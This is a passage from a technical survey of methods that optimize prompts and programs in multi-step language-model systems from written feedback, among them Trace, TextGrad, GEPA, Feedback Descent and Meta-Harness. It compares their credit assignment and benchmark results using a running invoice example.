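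For a graph with N nodes, each with at most W connections, Trace's backward pass takes O(W N² log N) time and O(W N) extra space. At each node, Trace may have to merge W subgraphs of up to N nodes each, and keeping them in order adds the factor log N. Ordinary backpropagation takes O(W N d²) time and O(d) space, where d is the largest dimension of any value. The two methods scale differently with N because the subgraph grows as Trace passes it back, while a gradient stays the same size however long the network is.

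Cheng and colleagues prove that some growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Their example program compares a k-digit binary number with a reference, one digit at a time and in an arbitrary order, and returns a message such as "check 3 failed". To use this message, the optimizer needs a record of which digit each check examined, and that record gets longer as k grows. The record lets the optimizer flip the wrong digit directly instead of considering 2^k numbers. In practice, the merging adds little overhead because Trace passes references to values instead of copying them, and Cheng and colleagues expect problems only with millions of nodes.

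The optimizer, OptoPrime, reaches a size limit much sooner because the whole minimal subgraph has to fit in a language model's context. Its developers doubt that it can handle thousands of nodes. OptoPrime presents the subgraph to the model as a short program, with the computed values, a description of each operation and the feedback. In a single call, the model explains what the feedback implies and suggests new values for any of the parameters. In the invoice example, it could rewrite prompt A and leave prompt B alone.

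Trace also uses crashes as feedback. If a step raises an error, the graph ends there and the error message becomes f. Developers can use this to narrow the search. For example, if invoices state how many rows they have, a check after call A can raise an error whenever the count doesn't match. The graph then stops before call B, so there is no reason for the optimizer to edit B's prompt.

Cheng and colleagues tested how much the trace helps by hiding it from OptoPrime. In 30 randomly generated numerical problems, the feedback stated only whether the output should be larger or smaller. With the trace, OptoPrime did as well as Adam, a standard gradient-based method. Without it, OptoPrime did poorly, because the feedback gave a direction for the output but the optimizer had to change an input. Hiding the trace also greatly reduced OptoPrime's success at writing code to control a simulated robot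 arm.

### TextGrad's comments

TextGrad also goes through the graph in reverse, but it generates new text along the way. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write the rule in the notation of calculus, as a metaphor:

∂L/∂v = ⋃ ∇(v, w, ∂L/∂w), over every w that uses v directly

In TextGrad, ∂L/∂v is a comment on how to improve the value v. A language model writes this comment after reading v, a later value w that uses v, and the comment on w. If several later values use v, TextGrad collects the comments from all of them.

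Given the feedback "the total should be 1,420", a run on the invoice might go like this:

1. The comment on the reply is that it should state 1,420.
2. The comment on the sum is that it is 180 too low. The comment on prompt B is that it should tell B to double-check the total.
3. The comment on the rows is that they are missing 180.
4. The comment on prompt A is that it should ask for every row.
5. Two more calls rewrite the two prompts.

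Prompt A gets a sensible edit and prompt B an unnecessary one, but this result depends on every comment in the chain. If the comment on the reply had attributed the error to call B swapping two digits, the next comment might have described the sum as correct, and prompt A would have received no useful feedback. If each comment independently had a 90% chance of being right, all five would be right 59% of the time, and all ten in a longer chain would be right 35% of the time.

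This accumulation of errors is one of two weaknesses that Lee and colleagues describe in their survey. The other is that the number of model calls grows with the size of the system. A graph with n links needs up to n calls for comments, plus the calls that rewrite the parameters. The invoice graph has five links, so TextGrad could use five calls for comments and two for rewriting, while OptoPrime uses one call.

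Rewriting each parameter separately can also cause conflicts. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a program that returns "true" only when two tests disagree. If the tests agree, changing either input can fix the output, but changing both makes them agree again. Something similar could happen with the invoice if prompt A were rewritten to request every row and prompt B were rewritten to have B add any amount that seemed to be missing. OptoPrime avoids this because it chooses all the changes together.

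TextGrad's advantage is that each call has a small, well-defined task, so no single call has to process the whole trace. This could matter in a large system.

### The 2024 results

The original experiments provide little evidence about which method is better at finding the part at fault, because TextGrad's main results came from revising one thing at a time, such as a prompt, a molecule or a piece of code. On a set of hard programming problems, TextGrad solved 36%, compared with 31% for Reflexion and 23% for GPT-4o without revision. *Nature* published a later version of the TextGrad paper in 2025, under the title *Optimizing Generative AI by Backpropagating Language Model Feedback*.

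Trace scored 78.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, using prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The prompt optimizer in DSPy, a library for building programs out of language-model calls, scored 71.6%. But Trace could also edit two functions, including the one that extracted the final answer, so its advantage may have come from having more to edit.

Cheng and colleagues also ran OptoPrime on six of TextGrad's tasks. The two methods scored within a point of each other on five tasks, and on the sixth, a set of science questions, OptoPrime scored 59.6% and TextGrad 53.2%. TextGrad took 1.6 to 2.6 times as long on the five tasks with reported times. Each task had only one text to revise, so the comparison mostly measures the methods' speed and the quality of their revisions.

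Trace's developers now maintain OpenTrace, an open-source library that still records a Python program's run as a graph for an optimizer to use. Lee and colleagues list several successors to TextGrad, including REVOLVE, which adds a history of earlier prompts and responses, and LLM-AutoDiff, which handles systems that call the same component repeatedly.

### Showing the other inputs

In TextGrad's equation, the comment on prompt A depends on the prompt, the rows and the comment on the rows, but not on the invoice. The model therefore has no way to detect that the missing row came just after a page break. Trace's minimal subgraph does include the invoice.

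*How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (Wang, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that fills this gap by taking a step's other inputs into account when commenting on one of them. The paper criticizes OptoPrime for a different reason: the minimal subgraph contains the relevant facts but doesn't show how each part should change. The optimizer has to work that out from a graph that gets longer as the system gets deeper.

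Wang and colleagues' method scored 93.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 83.9% for OptoPrime and 78.2% for TextGrad. On programming tasks, it scored 27.8%, about the same as TextGrad's 27.6%. Its lead over OptoPrime on BIG-Bench Hard is harder to interpret. It scored 82.5% on the language tasks and 85.6% on the algorithmic ones, while OptoPrime scored 42.3% and 50.4%. But the original Trace paper reported 75.8% and 80.6% for OptoPrime, and Wang and colleagues could not reproduce those scores. Against them, the lead shrinks to 6.7 and 5.0 points.

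A separate experiment tested the change more directly. The system had to decide whether political statements were lies. Five prompts each covered one attribute, such as the speaker's party, and a sixth combined the analyses. The table gives the accuracy with different parts of the method removed, and the standard error over five runs.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.2% ± 3.2 |
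| No feedback in the rewriting step | 66.0% ± 2.8 |
| Comments that ignore the other inputs | 63.2% ± 4.1 |
| No acceptance test | 49.2% ± 5.0 |

Ignoring the other inputs lowered the score by 8 points, but that is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference. The acceptance test had a much larger effect than anything in the comments.

### Long chains

Comments face a further problem as systems get deeper. If each comment repeats everything from the comments before it, the text keeps growing. If each one summarizes instead, the details gradually disappear. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, express this trade-off as a bound on the useful information that survives k links:

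information ≤ κ × B × α^k

B is the length of the message in tokens, κ is the most information a token can carry, and α is the share of the information that survives each link. If 80% survives each link, about 11% is left after ten links, so keeping the original amount would take a message roughly nine times as long. The formula assumes that every link loses the same share, which may not be true of real comments.

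In a test that lengthened a code-writing system from 4 to 20 steps by adding tasks such as reformatting and improving documentation, TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens to over 32,000. When TextGrad summarized its comments to keep them short, the share of components that improved after receiving feedback fell from 36% to 5%. A specific correction about an undefined variable could turn into advice to improve code quality. The extra steps did little real work, so this was more a stress test of long chains than a test of typical systems.

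An alternative, Textual Equilibrium Propagation, avoids passing comments along the chain. First, local critics judge each component's output against a rubric and suggest improvements until the scores level off. Then the method makes small edits to each prompt, guided by the whole system's goal, and keeps only those that don't reduce performance on validation tasks. In the 20-step system, 33% of components still improved, compared with 37% in the 4-step one.

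The local critics alone were not enough. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the full method scored 48.7 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones. Without the edits guided by the overall goal, it scored 22.3, below the 33.9 of a system with no optimization. Similarly, call A could produce a list of rows that meets every general standard of clarity but isn't what the next step needs.

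### Deciding whether to pass a comment on

Shorter comments can still go to the wrong place. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, describe three ways this happens, which are easy to picture with the invoice:

- In signal blockage, the comment becomes so general that prompt A receives only "be more accurate".
- In downstream over-correction, call B copies the sum correctly, but its prompt gets an instruction to guess at missing amounts.
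- In upstream pollution, call B misreports a correct sum, and the comment leads to a harmful change in prompt A.

TextResNet has a language model divide each comment about a component into a local part, which the component can act on, and an upstream part about its input. If the problem is entirely local, the system sends a stop signal upstream. If it is entirely in the input, the component's prompt stays the same. A scheduler then chooses which component to update, favoring those with the most local complaints.

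Huang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the outputs of the first component, so that later components received readable text about the wrong question. The last component's comments correctly attributed the error to its input 96% of the time. But every error in this test came from upstream, and a model that always attributed errors to the input would have scored 100%, so the test doesn't measure how often TextResNet wrongly attributes a local fault to an earlier component.

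Adding the parts of TextResNet to TextGrad one at a time raised the score on HotpotQA with each addition. Keeping earlier results available to later steps raised it from 24.9 to 32.2, dividing the comments raised it to 36.7, and controlling where they went raised it to 37.7. The scheduler then raised it to 46.2, the largest gain. Knowing which component to work on next seems to have mattered more here than cleaning up every comment, although the scheduler relies on the divided comments to count local complaints.

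### Finding the faulty agent first

A system can also make that choice before it writes any comments for individual components. Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LLM-Based Multi-Agent System with Textual Feedback*, tested this on a team of software-writing agents with roles such as programmer and test engineer. A language model they call the locator read the task, the feedback on the finished software, the agents' roles and their messages to each other. It named the agents that had performed badly and explained why. An optimizer used those explanations to rewrite the agents' prompts.

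They compared this with direct optimization, which rewrote all the prompts using the overall feedback. This comparison is better treated as a test of skipping the locator. They present direct optimization as equivalent to TextGrad, but their description of it has no step-by-step comments. GPT-4 filled every role in the experiment. The optimizer used 5 software descriptions, and the results cover 100 others.

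| Measure | Original prompts | Direct optimization | With locator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality (0–10) | 6.90 | 6.74 | 7.26 |
| Robustness (0–10) | 6.75 | 7.11 | 7.74 |
| Test coverage (0–10) | 0.32 | 6.31 | 7.81 |
| Lines of documentation | 3.80 | 16.07 | 20.33 |
| Style violations (lower is better) | 6.62 | 6.90 | 3.24 |

The last column shows Shen and colleagues' best overall setting, which collected new feedback after each update and rewrote all the faulty agents' prompts in one call. All six settings they tried beat direct optimization on all five measures. Updating one randomly chosen faulty agent at a time usually worked less well than updating all of them.

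GPT-4 scored the first three measures and also wrote the feedback on them, so the agents may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4 scores highly. The count of style violations is stronger evidence because an ordinary program produced it. Direct optimization left slightly more violations than the original prompts, while the version with the locator cut them by about half. However, the locator supplied both a name and an explanation, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

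### Testing what each part contributes

All of these methods rely on a language model to read a record and judge what went wrong. Another option is to change one component's output and see how the final result changes. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) does this to train a local reward function for each component, which scores the component's output by how much it should help the final result.

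For call A, Optimas would generate two different lists of rows from the same invoice. It would run the rest of the system several times with each list, and label the one with the better average result as the winner. The local reward function r learns from many such pairs by minimizing this loss:

−log σ(r(better output) − r(worse output))

The function σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.31 if r gives the better list a score of 2 and the worse list a score of 1, and about 1.31 if the scores are swapped. Optimas can improve call A by looking for outputs with a high local reward, without running the whole system every time. Since a change to one component can alter which outputs help the others, Optimas keeps updating the reward functions with small batches of new comparisons.

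Wu and colleagues compared the reward functions with GPT-4o, which was given 20 examples and judged the same kind of pairs. The reward functions picked the better output 78.0% of the time on average, while GPT-4o did so 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. This is a reason to be cautious about asking a model which intermediate output looks better. Tracing a known failure is a somewhat different task, because the model can also examine the later steps and the feedback on the result.

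### Comparing the gains

Optimas, TextResNet and Textual Equilibrium Propagation report results on the same four benchmarks: HotpotQA, PubMedQA (medical questions), STaRK-Prime (searches of a biomedical database) and BigCodeBench (programming). The measures differ, but a higher score is always better.

| Method | HotpotQA | PubMedQA | STaRK-Prime | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized system | 33.8 | 57.5 | 40.7 | 36.7 |
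| TextGrad | 24.9 | 57.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| DSPy | 44.9 | 60.3 | 41.4 | 33.8 |
| TextResNet | 46.2 | 60.3 | 41.8 | 37.9 |
| Textual Equilibrium Propagation | 48.7 | 62.0 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Optimas | 50.5 | 69.1 | 50.5 | 38.9 |

TextGrad did worse than the unoptimized system on three of the four benchmarks. Three papers report this result, but not independently. Their figures for TextGrad and DSPy are identical to the second decimal, including the margins of error, and the two later papers take their system designs from Optimas. If TextGrad was poorly set up in the one set of runs behind these figures, it would look bad in all three papers.

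DSPy, a more demanding comparison, searches for better prompts using scores and does not trace comments back through the system, yet it beat TextGrad by 20 points on HotpotQA. TextResNet beat DSPy by only 1.3 points, and Textual Equilibrium Propagation beat it by 3.8. Both leads are small, since the HotpotQA test had 100 questions. BigCodeBench had only 70 test tasks, and the best method's lead over the unoptimized system was less than two tasks.

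Optimas has the largest gains, but it can also change model weights, numerical settings and the choice of model. On PubMedQA, a method that only chose which model to use for each component reached 67.9, so better credit assignment can't account for most of Optimas's lead there. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best competing method on five benchmarks, including one on product recommendations. For two of the five, their table includes a stronger competing method than the one they used. Using the strongest method for every benchmark lowers the average gain to about 10.6%.

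None of the three papers tested OptoPrime. It uses a single call, which avoids the chain of comments that caused TextGrad's problems, but the model has to find the fault in a trace that gets longer with every step. These benchmarks therefore don't show whether, in a deep system, reading the whole trace at once would assign blame better than a series of comments.

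## Turning feedback into a better prompt or program

Correctly tracing the missing row to prompt A doesn't guarantee that the optimizer will write a better prompt. The instruction "carry rows across page breaks" would fix the faulty invoice. But some invoices print a subtotal marked "carried forward" at the top of each new page, and call A might now list that subtotal as a row. The feedback on the first invoice doesn't cover this case, so the optimizer can only find out by running the new prompt on other invoices.

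Comments are also hard to use for choosing between candidates. If one prompt misses rows after page breaks and another lists subtotals as rows, the comments don't show which prompt makes fewer mistakes overall. A program can compare them by averaging each prompt's scores over a hundred invoices. Most methods therefore use the text to propose a change, then use a score, or at least a preference between two candidates, to decide whether to keep it. The methods differ mainly in which earlier candidates they build on and how much of the record the optimizer reads.

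### GEPA's loop

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, starts from a system with simple prompts and splits the training examples into two sets, one for feedback and one for scoring. A candidate is a complete set of prompts for the system, and GEPA keeps a pool of them. Agrawal and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. GEPA chooses a parent from the pool, which at first contains only the original system.
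2. It chooses one module, meaning one of the system's model calls. The modules take turns, so GEPA might revise prompt A in one round and prompt B in the next.
3. It runs the parent on a small batch from the feedback set and records the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning.
4. It collects text from the evaluator. A test of generated code, for example, compiles, runs and times the code before it produces a score, and each of these steps can produce useful messages.
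5. A language model reads the module's prompt, the traces and the evaluator's text. It works out which instructions, or missing instructions, led to the successes and failures, and writes a new prompt for that module.
6. GEPA runs the new candidate on the same batch and discards it if the average score doesn't rise.
7. If the score does rise, GEPA runs the candidate on the whole scoring set and adds it to the pool.

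The loop repeats until the budget of rollouts runs out. GEPA then returns the candidate with the highest average on the scoring set.

GEPA edits the modules in rotation, without first checking which one caused the failure. If call A dropped the row but call B is next in the rotation, the model will revise prompt B, and only the acceptance test can reject the useless edit.

GEPA's revisions can add a lot to a prompt. In a system that answers HotpotQA questions with two searches, the original prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA added an explanation that the first search has already used the question itself, so the second should look for documents the first one missed. It also added a warning against paraphrasing the question, which was the fault Kim, Seo and colleagues found in another harness, and an example: if the first search found the population of a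 small parish but the question is about the wider region, the second should search for the region.

### Keeping more than the best average

Suppose GEPA scores three candidates for prompt A on three invoices with ten rows each. The score is the share of rows that call A lists correctly.

| Candidate | Page breaks | Blank quantities | Discounts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
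| Q | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A search that always builds on the candidate with the best average would use only P, and one that keeps the top two would use P and R. But R is no better than P on any invoice. Q has the worst average but handles blank quantities perfectly, so its prompt probably contains something that P's prompt lacks.

GEPA chooses parents only from candidates that have the top score on at least one example. It also drops any candidate that is dominated, meaning that another is at least as good on every example and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier. GEPA picks among them in proportion to the number of examples on which each has the top score, so it would choose P two-thirds of the time, Q one-third, and R never. If Q becomes the parent and the batch includes an invoice with page breaks, the next revision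 can add a page-break rule to Q's prompt, which already handles blank quantities.

A weakness of this rule is that a candidate can lead on an example through luck, because a model's output varies between runs. Pareto selection still did better than two other rules when Agrawal and colleagues compared them on four tasks using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. It raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four. In one run, the search that always revised the best candidate found one improvement, then used the rest of its budget trying to improve on it without success. All three versions used the same kind of feedback and the same method of rewriting, so about half of GEPA's gain depended on how it chose which candidate to revise.

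GEPA can also merge two candidates by taking one module's prompt from each. This is useful if one line of candidates has improved prompt A and another has improved prompt B, but it can't combine two versions of prompt A. Merging raised the average gain over six tasks from 12.2 to 13.3 points with GPT-4.1 mini, but lowered it from 9.6 to 7.2 with Qwen3 8B.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

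Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, and with MIPROv2, which relies mostly on scores to search for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. The table gives the Qwen3 8B results from the version of the paper published in 2026, which differ from those in earlier versions.

| Task | Original | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
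|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

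GEPA's average lead over GRPO is smaller here than the 10 points reported in the paper's abstract, a figure that leaves out the two mathematics tasks. GRPO won on AIME-2025, but only by about two of the test's 30 problems.

GEPA's largest lead over GRPO was 19 points, on HotpotQA. MIPROv2, which lacks GEPA's reflection on traces, also beat GRPO there by 12 points, so most of that gap doesn't require written feedback. It may only show that a few changes to the prompts helped this system more than GRPO's changes to the weights.

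GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA's budget averaged 3,936. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA spent most of its rollouts on the scoring set, which gives the optimizer no text to read. It needed 79 to 737 feedback rollouts to reach its best prompts, so deciding which revisions to keep took many more rollouts than producing them.

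With GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, GEPA gained 12.2 points on average, TextGrad 6.1, MIPROv2 5.6 and Trace's OptoPrime 3.3. On HotpotQA, TextGrad raised the score from 38.0 to 62.3. TextGrad had made a HotpotQA system worse in the runs reported with Optimas. That now looks more like a problem with that setup than with the method.

The score also determines what the search optimizes for. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed it, so that GEPA kept prompts that lowered accuracy, the search found a prompt that cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt still described the task correctly, but it mixed in trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The model ended most responses with the literal placeholder for the answer instead of a number.

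### Feedback Descent

A score isn't always available, and it may be easier to say which of two versions of a drawing or essay is better. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses such comparisons in a simpler search that keeps only the current best candidate.

In each round, a language model reads the current best artifact and the accumulated feedback, then writes a new version. The evaluator compares the two and returns a preference and a rationale, which explains why the winner is better and what would improve it. If the evaluator prefers the new version, that version becomes the current best. The rationale is added to the feedback either way. For example, if a new prompt loses because it makes the model list subtotals as rows, the next prompt can handle page breaks without repeating that mistake.

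The paper's pseudocode clears the history after each win, so the next round starts without complaints that compared candidates with the replaced artifact. The paper's prose, however, describes a history that keeps growing.

### Why a direction might beat a score

Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect rationales to help. Suppose each artifact corresponds to a point z in a space with d dimensions, and its score r(z) changes smoothly from point to point. On a simple hill with one peak, the best of N random guesses has an expected shortfall from the top score that shrinks no faster than about

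N^(−2/d)

In d dimensions, halving the shortfall then takes 2^(d/2) times as many guesses. The factor is 2 in 2 dimensions, 1,024 in 20 and about a million in 40.

Now suppose that feedback turns each edit into a step v that points uphill on average:

E[v] = α∇r(z), with α > 0, and E‖v − E[v]‖² ≤ σ²‖∇r(z)‖²

Here ∇r(z) is the gradient of the score, and σ measures how much individual edits stray from their average direction. With a suitable step size, the expected shortfall satisfies

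shortfall after a step ≤ (1 − μα² / (L(α² + σ²))) × shortfall before it

L limits how quickly the slope can change, and μ sets how steep the slope must be wherever the score is below its maximum. The dimension d doesn't appear in the formula. If L/μ is 10, α is 1 and the edits are perfect (σ = 0), each step removes at least 10% of the shortfall, and seven steps halve it. If the typical error is three times as large as the gradient (σ = 3), each step removes 1%, and halving the shortfall takes 69 steps.

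This result needs several assumptions that may fail for text. The space of possible prompts or programs must have no false peaks, where every small edit makes things worse, and nobody has shown that this holds. The edits must also point in the right direction on average, much like the unbiased feedback that HELiX's guarantee requires. Lee and colleagues present the result as motivation for their method, not as a guarantee for text.

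Each comment must also give the direction in every dimension at once. According to the paper, if a comment reveals the slope in only one randomly chosen dimension, as "the coffee is too hot" does, the number of comments needed grows in proportion to d, so the advantage shrinks considerably.

The comparison also favors feedback because the score-only methods in the proofs are random guessing and an exhaustive grid search, neither of which uses earlier scores. If the score varies smoothly, a better method could change each dimension slightly in turn and estimate the whole gradient from d + 1 scores. The search would then be slower than one with feedback by a factor of roughly d, rather than exponentially slower. An optimizer can't do this with a prompt, though, because no one knows what the dimensions are. A comment such as "it lists subtotals as rows" helps by identifying something to change.

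### Feedback Descent on molecules and prompts

The most demanding test of Feedback Descent was on DOCKSTRING, a benchmark that uses simulation to predict how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Language models can edit molecules because a standard notation writes them as strings of text. The score was

−Vina − 10 × (1 − QED)

where Vina is the predicted binding energy (more negative is tighter) and QED rates how drug-like the molecule is, from 0 to 1. A molecule with a Vina of −11 and a QED of 0.8 scores 11 − 2 = 9.

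Starting from three simple molecules, including benzene, Feedback Descent reached an average score of 9.91 across six proteins. The best conventional method averaged 9.46, a reinforcement learning method 8.90, and TextGrad 7.89. TextGrad bases each new molecule only on the latest one. For three of the proteins, Feedback Descent found a molecule that scored higher than all 260,155 in the benchmark's database. Its scores were much lower without the rationales.

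The optimizer also had information that the conventional methods could not take as input, such as a description of the protein and comparisons with compounds known to act on it. The results show that a language model can use this knowledge, but they don't show that its search would be better if the conventional methods had the same information. The scores are also only predictions of how the molecules would bind.

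To compare two prompts, Lee and colleagues grouped the training examples by whether both prompts, only one or neither got the answer right. A language model then suggested what the examples in each group had in common, and a statistical test filtered out suggestions that didn't match the results. For invoices, one suggestion might be that the new prompt does worse when quantities are blank. With dozens of suggestions and a 10% significance threshold, a few will probably pass by chance, although the method also requires a large effect and at least three examples.

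Feedback Descent and GEPA did about equally well on the four tasks that don't involve mathematics. Feedback Descent averaged 62.4 to GEPA's 61.3 with Qwen3 8B, and 66.6 to GEPA's 67.0 with GPT-4.1 mini. This is surprising because Feedback Descent always builds on the current best candidate, and GEPA's gain halved when it followed that rule. Feedback Descent's carefully filtered comparisons may make up for the lack of a varied pool of candidates. But it also rewrites all the prompts together, so we can't tell from these results which difference mattered.

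### One interface for any text

GEPA was built for prompts, but its loop does not require the artifact to be a prompt. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to programs, agents and other text. The user mainly has to supply an evaluator that takes a candidate, and an example if there is one, and returns a score and side information.

f(candidate, example) = (score, side information)

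For an invoice, the evaluator might return a score of 0.9 along with the missing row, any error message and the running time. This side information is optional and can be text, structured data or images. The user can start from an existing artifact or just describe the goal. The system runs in one of three modes, depending on which examples the user supplies.

| Mode | Examples supplied | Result |
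|---|---|---|
| Single-task search | None | One solution to one problem |
| Multi-task search | A set of related problems | A separate solution to each |
| Generalization | Training and validation sets | One artifact for unseen examples |

Improving prompt A so that it works on future invoices is an example of generalization. When there is only one task, the system has no other examples from which to build a Pareto frontier, so it compares candidates on several measures of the same output.

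Agrawal and colleagues report gains on very different artifacts:

| Artifact | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent for ARC-AGI visual puzzles | 32.5% correct | 89.5% |
| Instructions for a coding agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.3% of tasks solved | 98.3% |
| Prompt for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME-2025 | 46.7% correct | 60.0% |
| Algorithm for sending data between clouds | Standard shortest path | 40.2% cheaper |
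| Policy for using cheap, interruptible servers | Simple deadline rule | 7.8% cheaper |
| 31 programs for graphics processors | PyTorch's versions | 87% at least as fast |

The ARC-AGI agent started as ten lines of code with one model call and grew to more than 300 lines. The final version infers a rule, writes code for it, runs the code to check it, and tries up to twice to repair it. If the code still fails, the agent asks the model for the answer directly. Some of the gain probably comes from the extra model calls per puzzle. The search cost $144.70, of which 70 cents went to reflection and the rest to running the agent.

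Specialized tools remain competitive on some problems. Across 56 numerical problems, *optimize_anything* beat Optuna, a standard optimization library, on 7, tied on 40 and lost on 9. The paper's summary of results includes only a smaller test, in which *optimize_anything* won on 7 of 10 problems where Optuna struggled.

The closest comparison with another language-model optimizer used a geometry problem in which 26 circles must fit into a square, with the sum of their radii as large as possible. It tested *optimize_anything* against OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving code. Both used GPT-5.1 to write revisions. *optimize_anything* reached 2.63598 after 63 evaluations ($3.18). OpenEvolve reached 2.4583 after 100 evaluations ($1.98) and 2.6307 after 200 ($6.85). The final scores differ by only 0.2%, so the clearer advantage of *optimize_anything*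 is that it needed fewer evaluations. Because the run compared two complete systems, the effect of side information can't be separated from that of the search method.

The search record shows how feedback can suggest a change of method. The evaluator reported the circles' positions, sizes and overlaps. When the radii collapsed, the optimizer switched to linear programming, which calculates the best radii for fixed centers. When poorly placed centers became the main problem, the optimizer changed how the program moved them. In both cases, a score alone would have shown only that the packing was poor.

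### When sharing across problems helps

In multi-task search, a candidate developed for one problem can become the parent of a solution to another. This worked well for the graphics-processor programs because many of them benefit from the same techniques, such as loading four numbers at once. Across 20 randomly chosen problems, separate searches matched PyTorch's speed on 50% and multi-task search on 90%. The share of programs at least 10% faster than PyTorch rose from 25% to 40%, but the share at least 20% faster stayed at 15%.

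For packing circles, sharing made the results worse. The 26-circle problem scored 2.6360 when searched alone, 2.6313 in a shared search covering 7 circle counts, and 2.5973 in one covering 11. The best arrangement changes unpredictably with the number of circles, so a good layout for one number helps little with another. With invoices, sharing could help or hurt. Suppliers whose software breaks pages in the same way could share a rule, but a rule for one supplier's unusual discounts might cause errors on other suppliers' invoices.

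### An agent that searches the record

In GEPA and Feedback Descent, what the optimizer reads is fixed in advance. In Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues let a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, choose what to read. The record of each earlier harness is stored in its own folder. The agent searches these folders with ordinary commands, opens the files it chooses, and writes new harnesses. The system checks that each new harness has a valid interface, evaluates it, and stores the results in a new folder. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

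Meta-Harness has no rule for choosing a parent and no acceptance test during the search. It keeps failed harnesses because their traces may help the agent later. It uses scores to select the final harnesses, and when there are two goals, such as high accuracy and short prompts, it returns the Pareto frontier.

On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the agent read a median of 82 files per round. About 41% were code from earlier harnesses and 40% were execution traces. Its log from this search shows how it used failed attempts:

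1. The first two harnesses combined sensible bug fixes with a new prompt that told the model to clean up after itself. They scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below the starting harness.
2. The agent suspected that the new prompt was making the model delete files it still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept two of the fixes. The result was only 1.1 points below the start, which supports the diagnosis.
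3. Three more changes, to the prompt or the control flow, also lowered the score.
4. The agent then left the existing steps alone and added a description of the computer's environment to the first prompt. This became the best harness so far.

An acceptance test would also have rejected the first two harnesses. But an optimizer given only the current best harness could not have compared the two failures and identified the prompt they shared.

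The final harness completed 76.4% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the hand-built harnesses the search started from. Another hand-built harness, ForgeCode, is listed at 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result from its public code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness completed 37.6% of the tasks and the next-best agent completed 35.5%. Each lead is about two tasks, and the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test. Lee and colleagues checked the harnesses for task-specific text, but this check can't rule out subtler overfitting.

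The other two experiments used separate test problems. For olympiad-level mathematics, Meta-Harness designed a way to look up similar solved problems, which raised accuracy on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models. A standard keyword search raised it by 3.4 points. In text classification, the new harness averaged 48.6% accuracy on three datasets, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness, and used less than a quarter as much added context. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. Accuracy on a chemistry dataset fell from 16% to 14%.

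Lee and colleagues also gave other optimizers the same number of evaluations on the classification task. On the examples used for the search, Meta-Harness's best harness scored 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for OpenEvolve and 40.2% for GEPA, two established search methods. Rewriting the starting harness independently each time, with no feedback from earlier attempts, produced one that scored 44.2%, higher than both OpenEvolve's and GEPA's.

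## What the evaluator should report, and how much of it to show

GEPA's optimizer reads messages from a few examples, while Meta-Harness lets its agent open any file from any earlier attempt. The two methods also choose and test revisions differently, so comparing their results can't show how much the feedback's content matters. A fairer test keeps the search the same and changes only what the optimizer can read. Three groups ran such tests in 2026, and a fourth varied the amount of feedback.

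### What each kind of report reveals

An evaluator for the invoice system could return any of these:

| Report | Example | What the optimizer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | The output is wrong |
| Sub-scores | Rows 0.9, arithmetic 1.0, wording 1.0 | Which aspect is weak |
| Failed test | Expected 10 rows, got 9 | How the output differs from the right one |
| Violated constraint | The total is 180 below the sum of the invoice's rows | Which rule the output breaks, and by how much |
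| Error message | Line 12: cannot read the amount | Where the program stopped |
| Profile | Call A uses 80% of the tokens | Where the time or money goes |
| Full trace | The invoice, A's rows, the sum and B's reply | The evidence for working out a cause |
| Advice | Carry rows across page breaks | What to change, if the diagnosis is right |

A program can produce everything in this table except the advice without knowing what caused the error.

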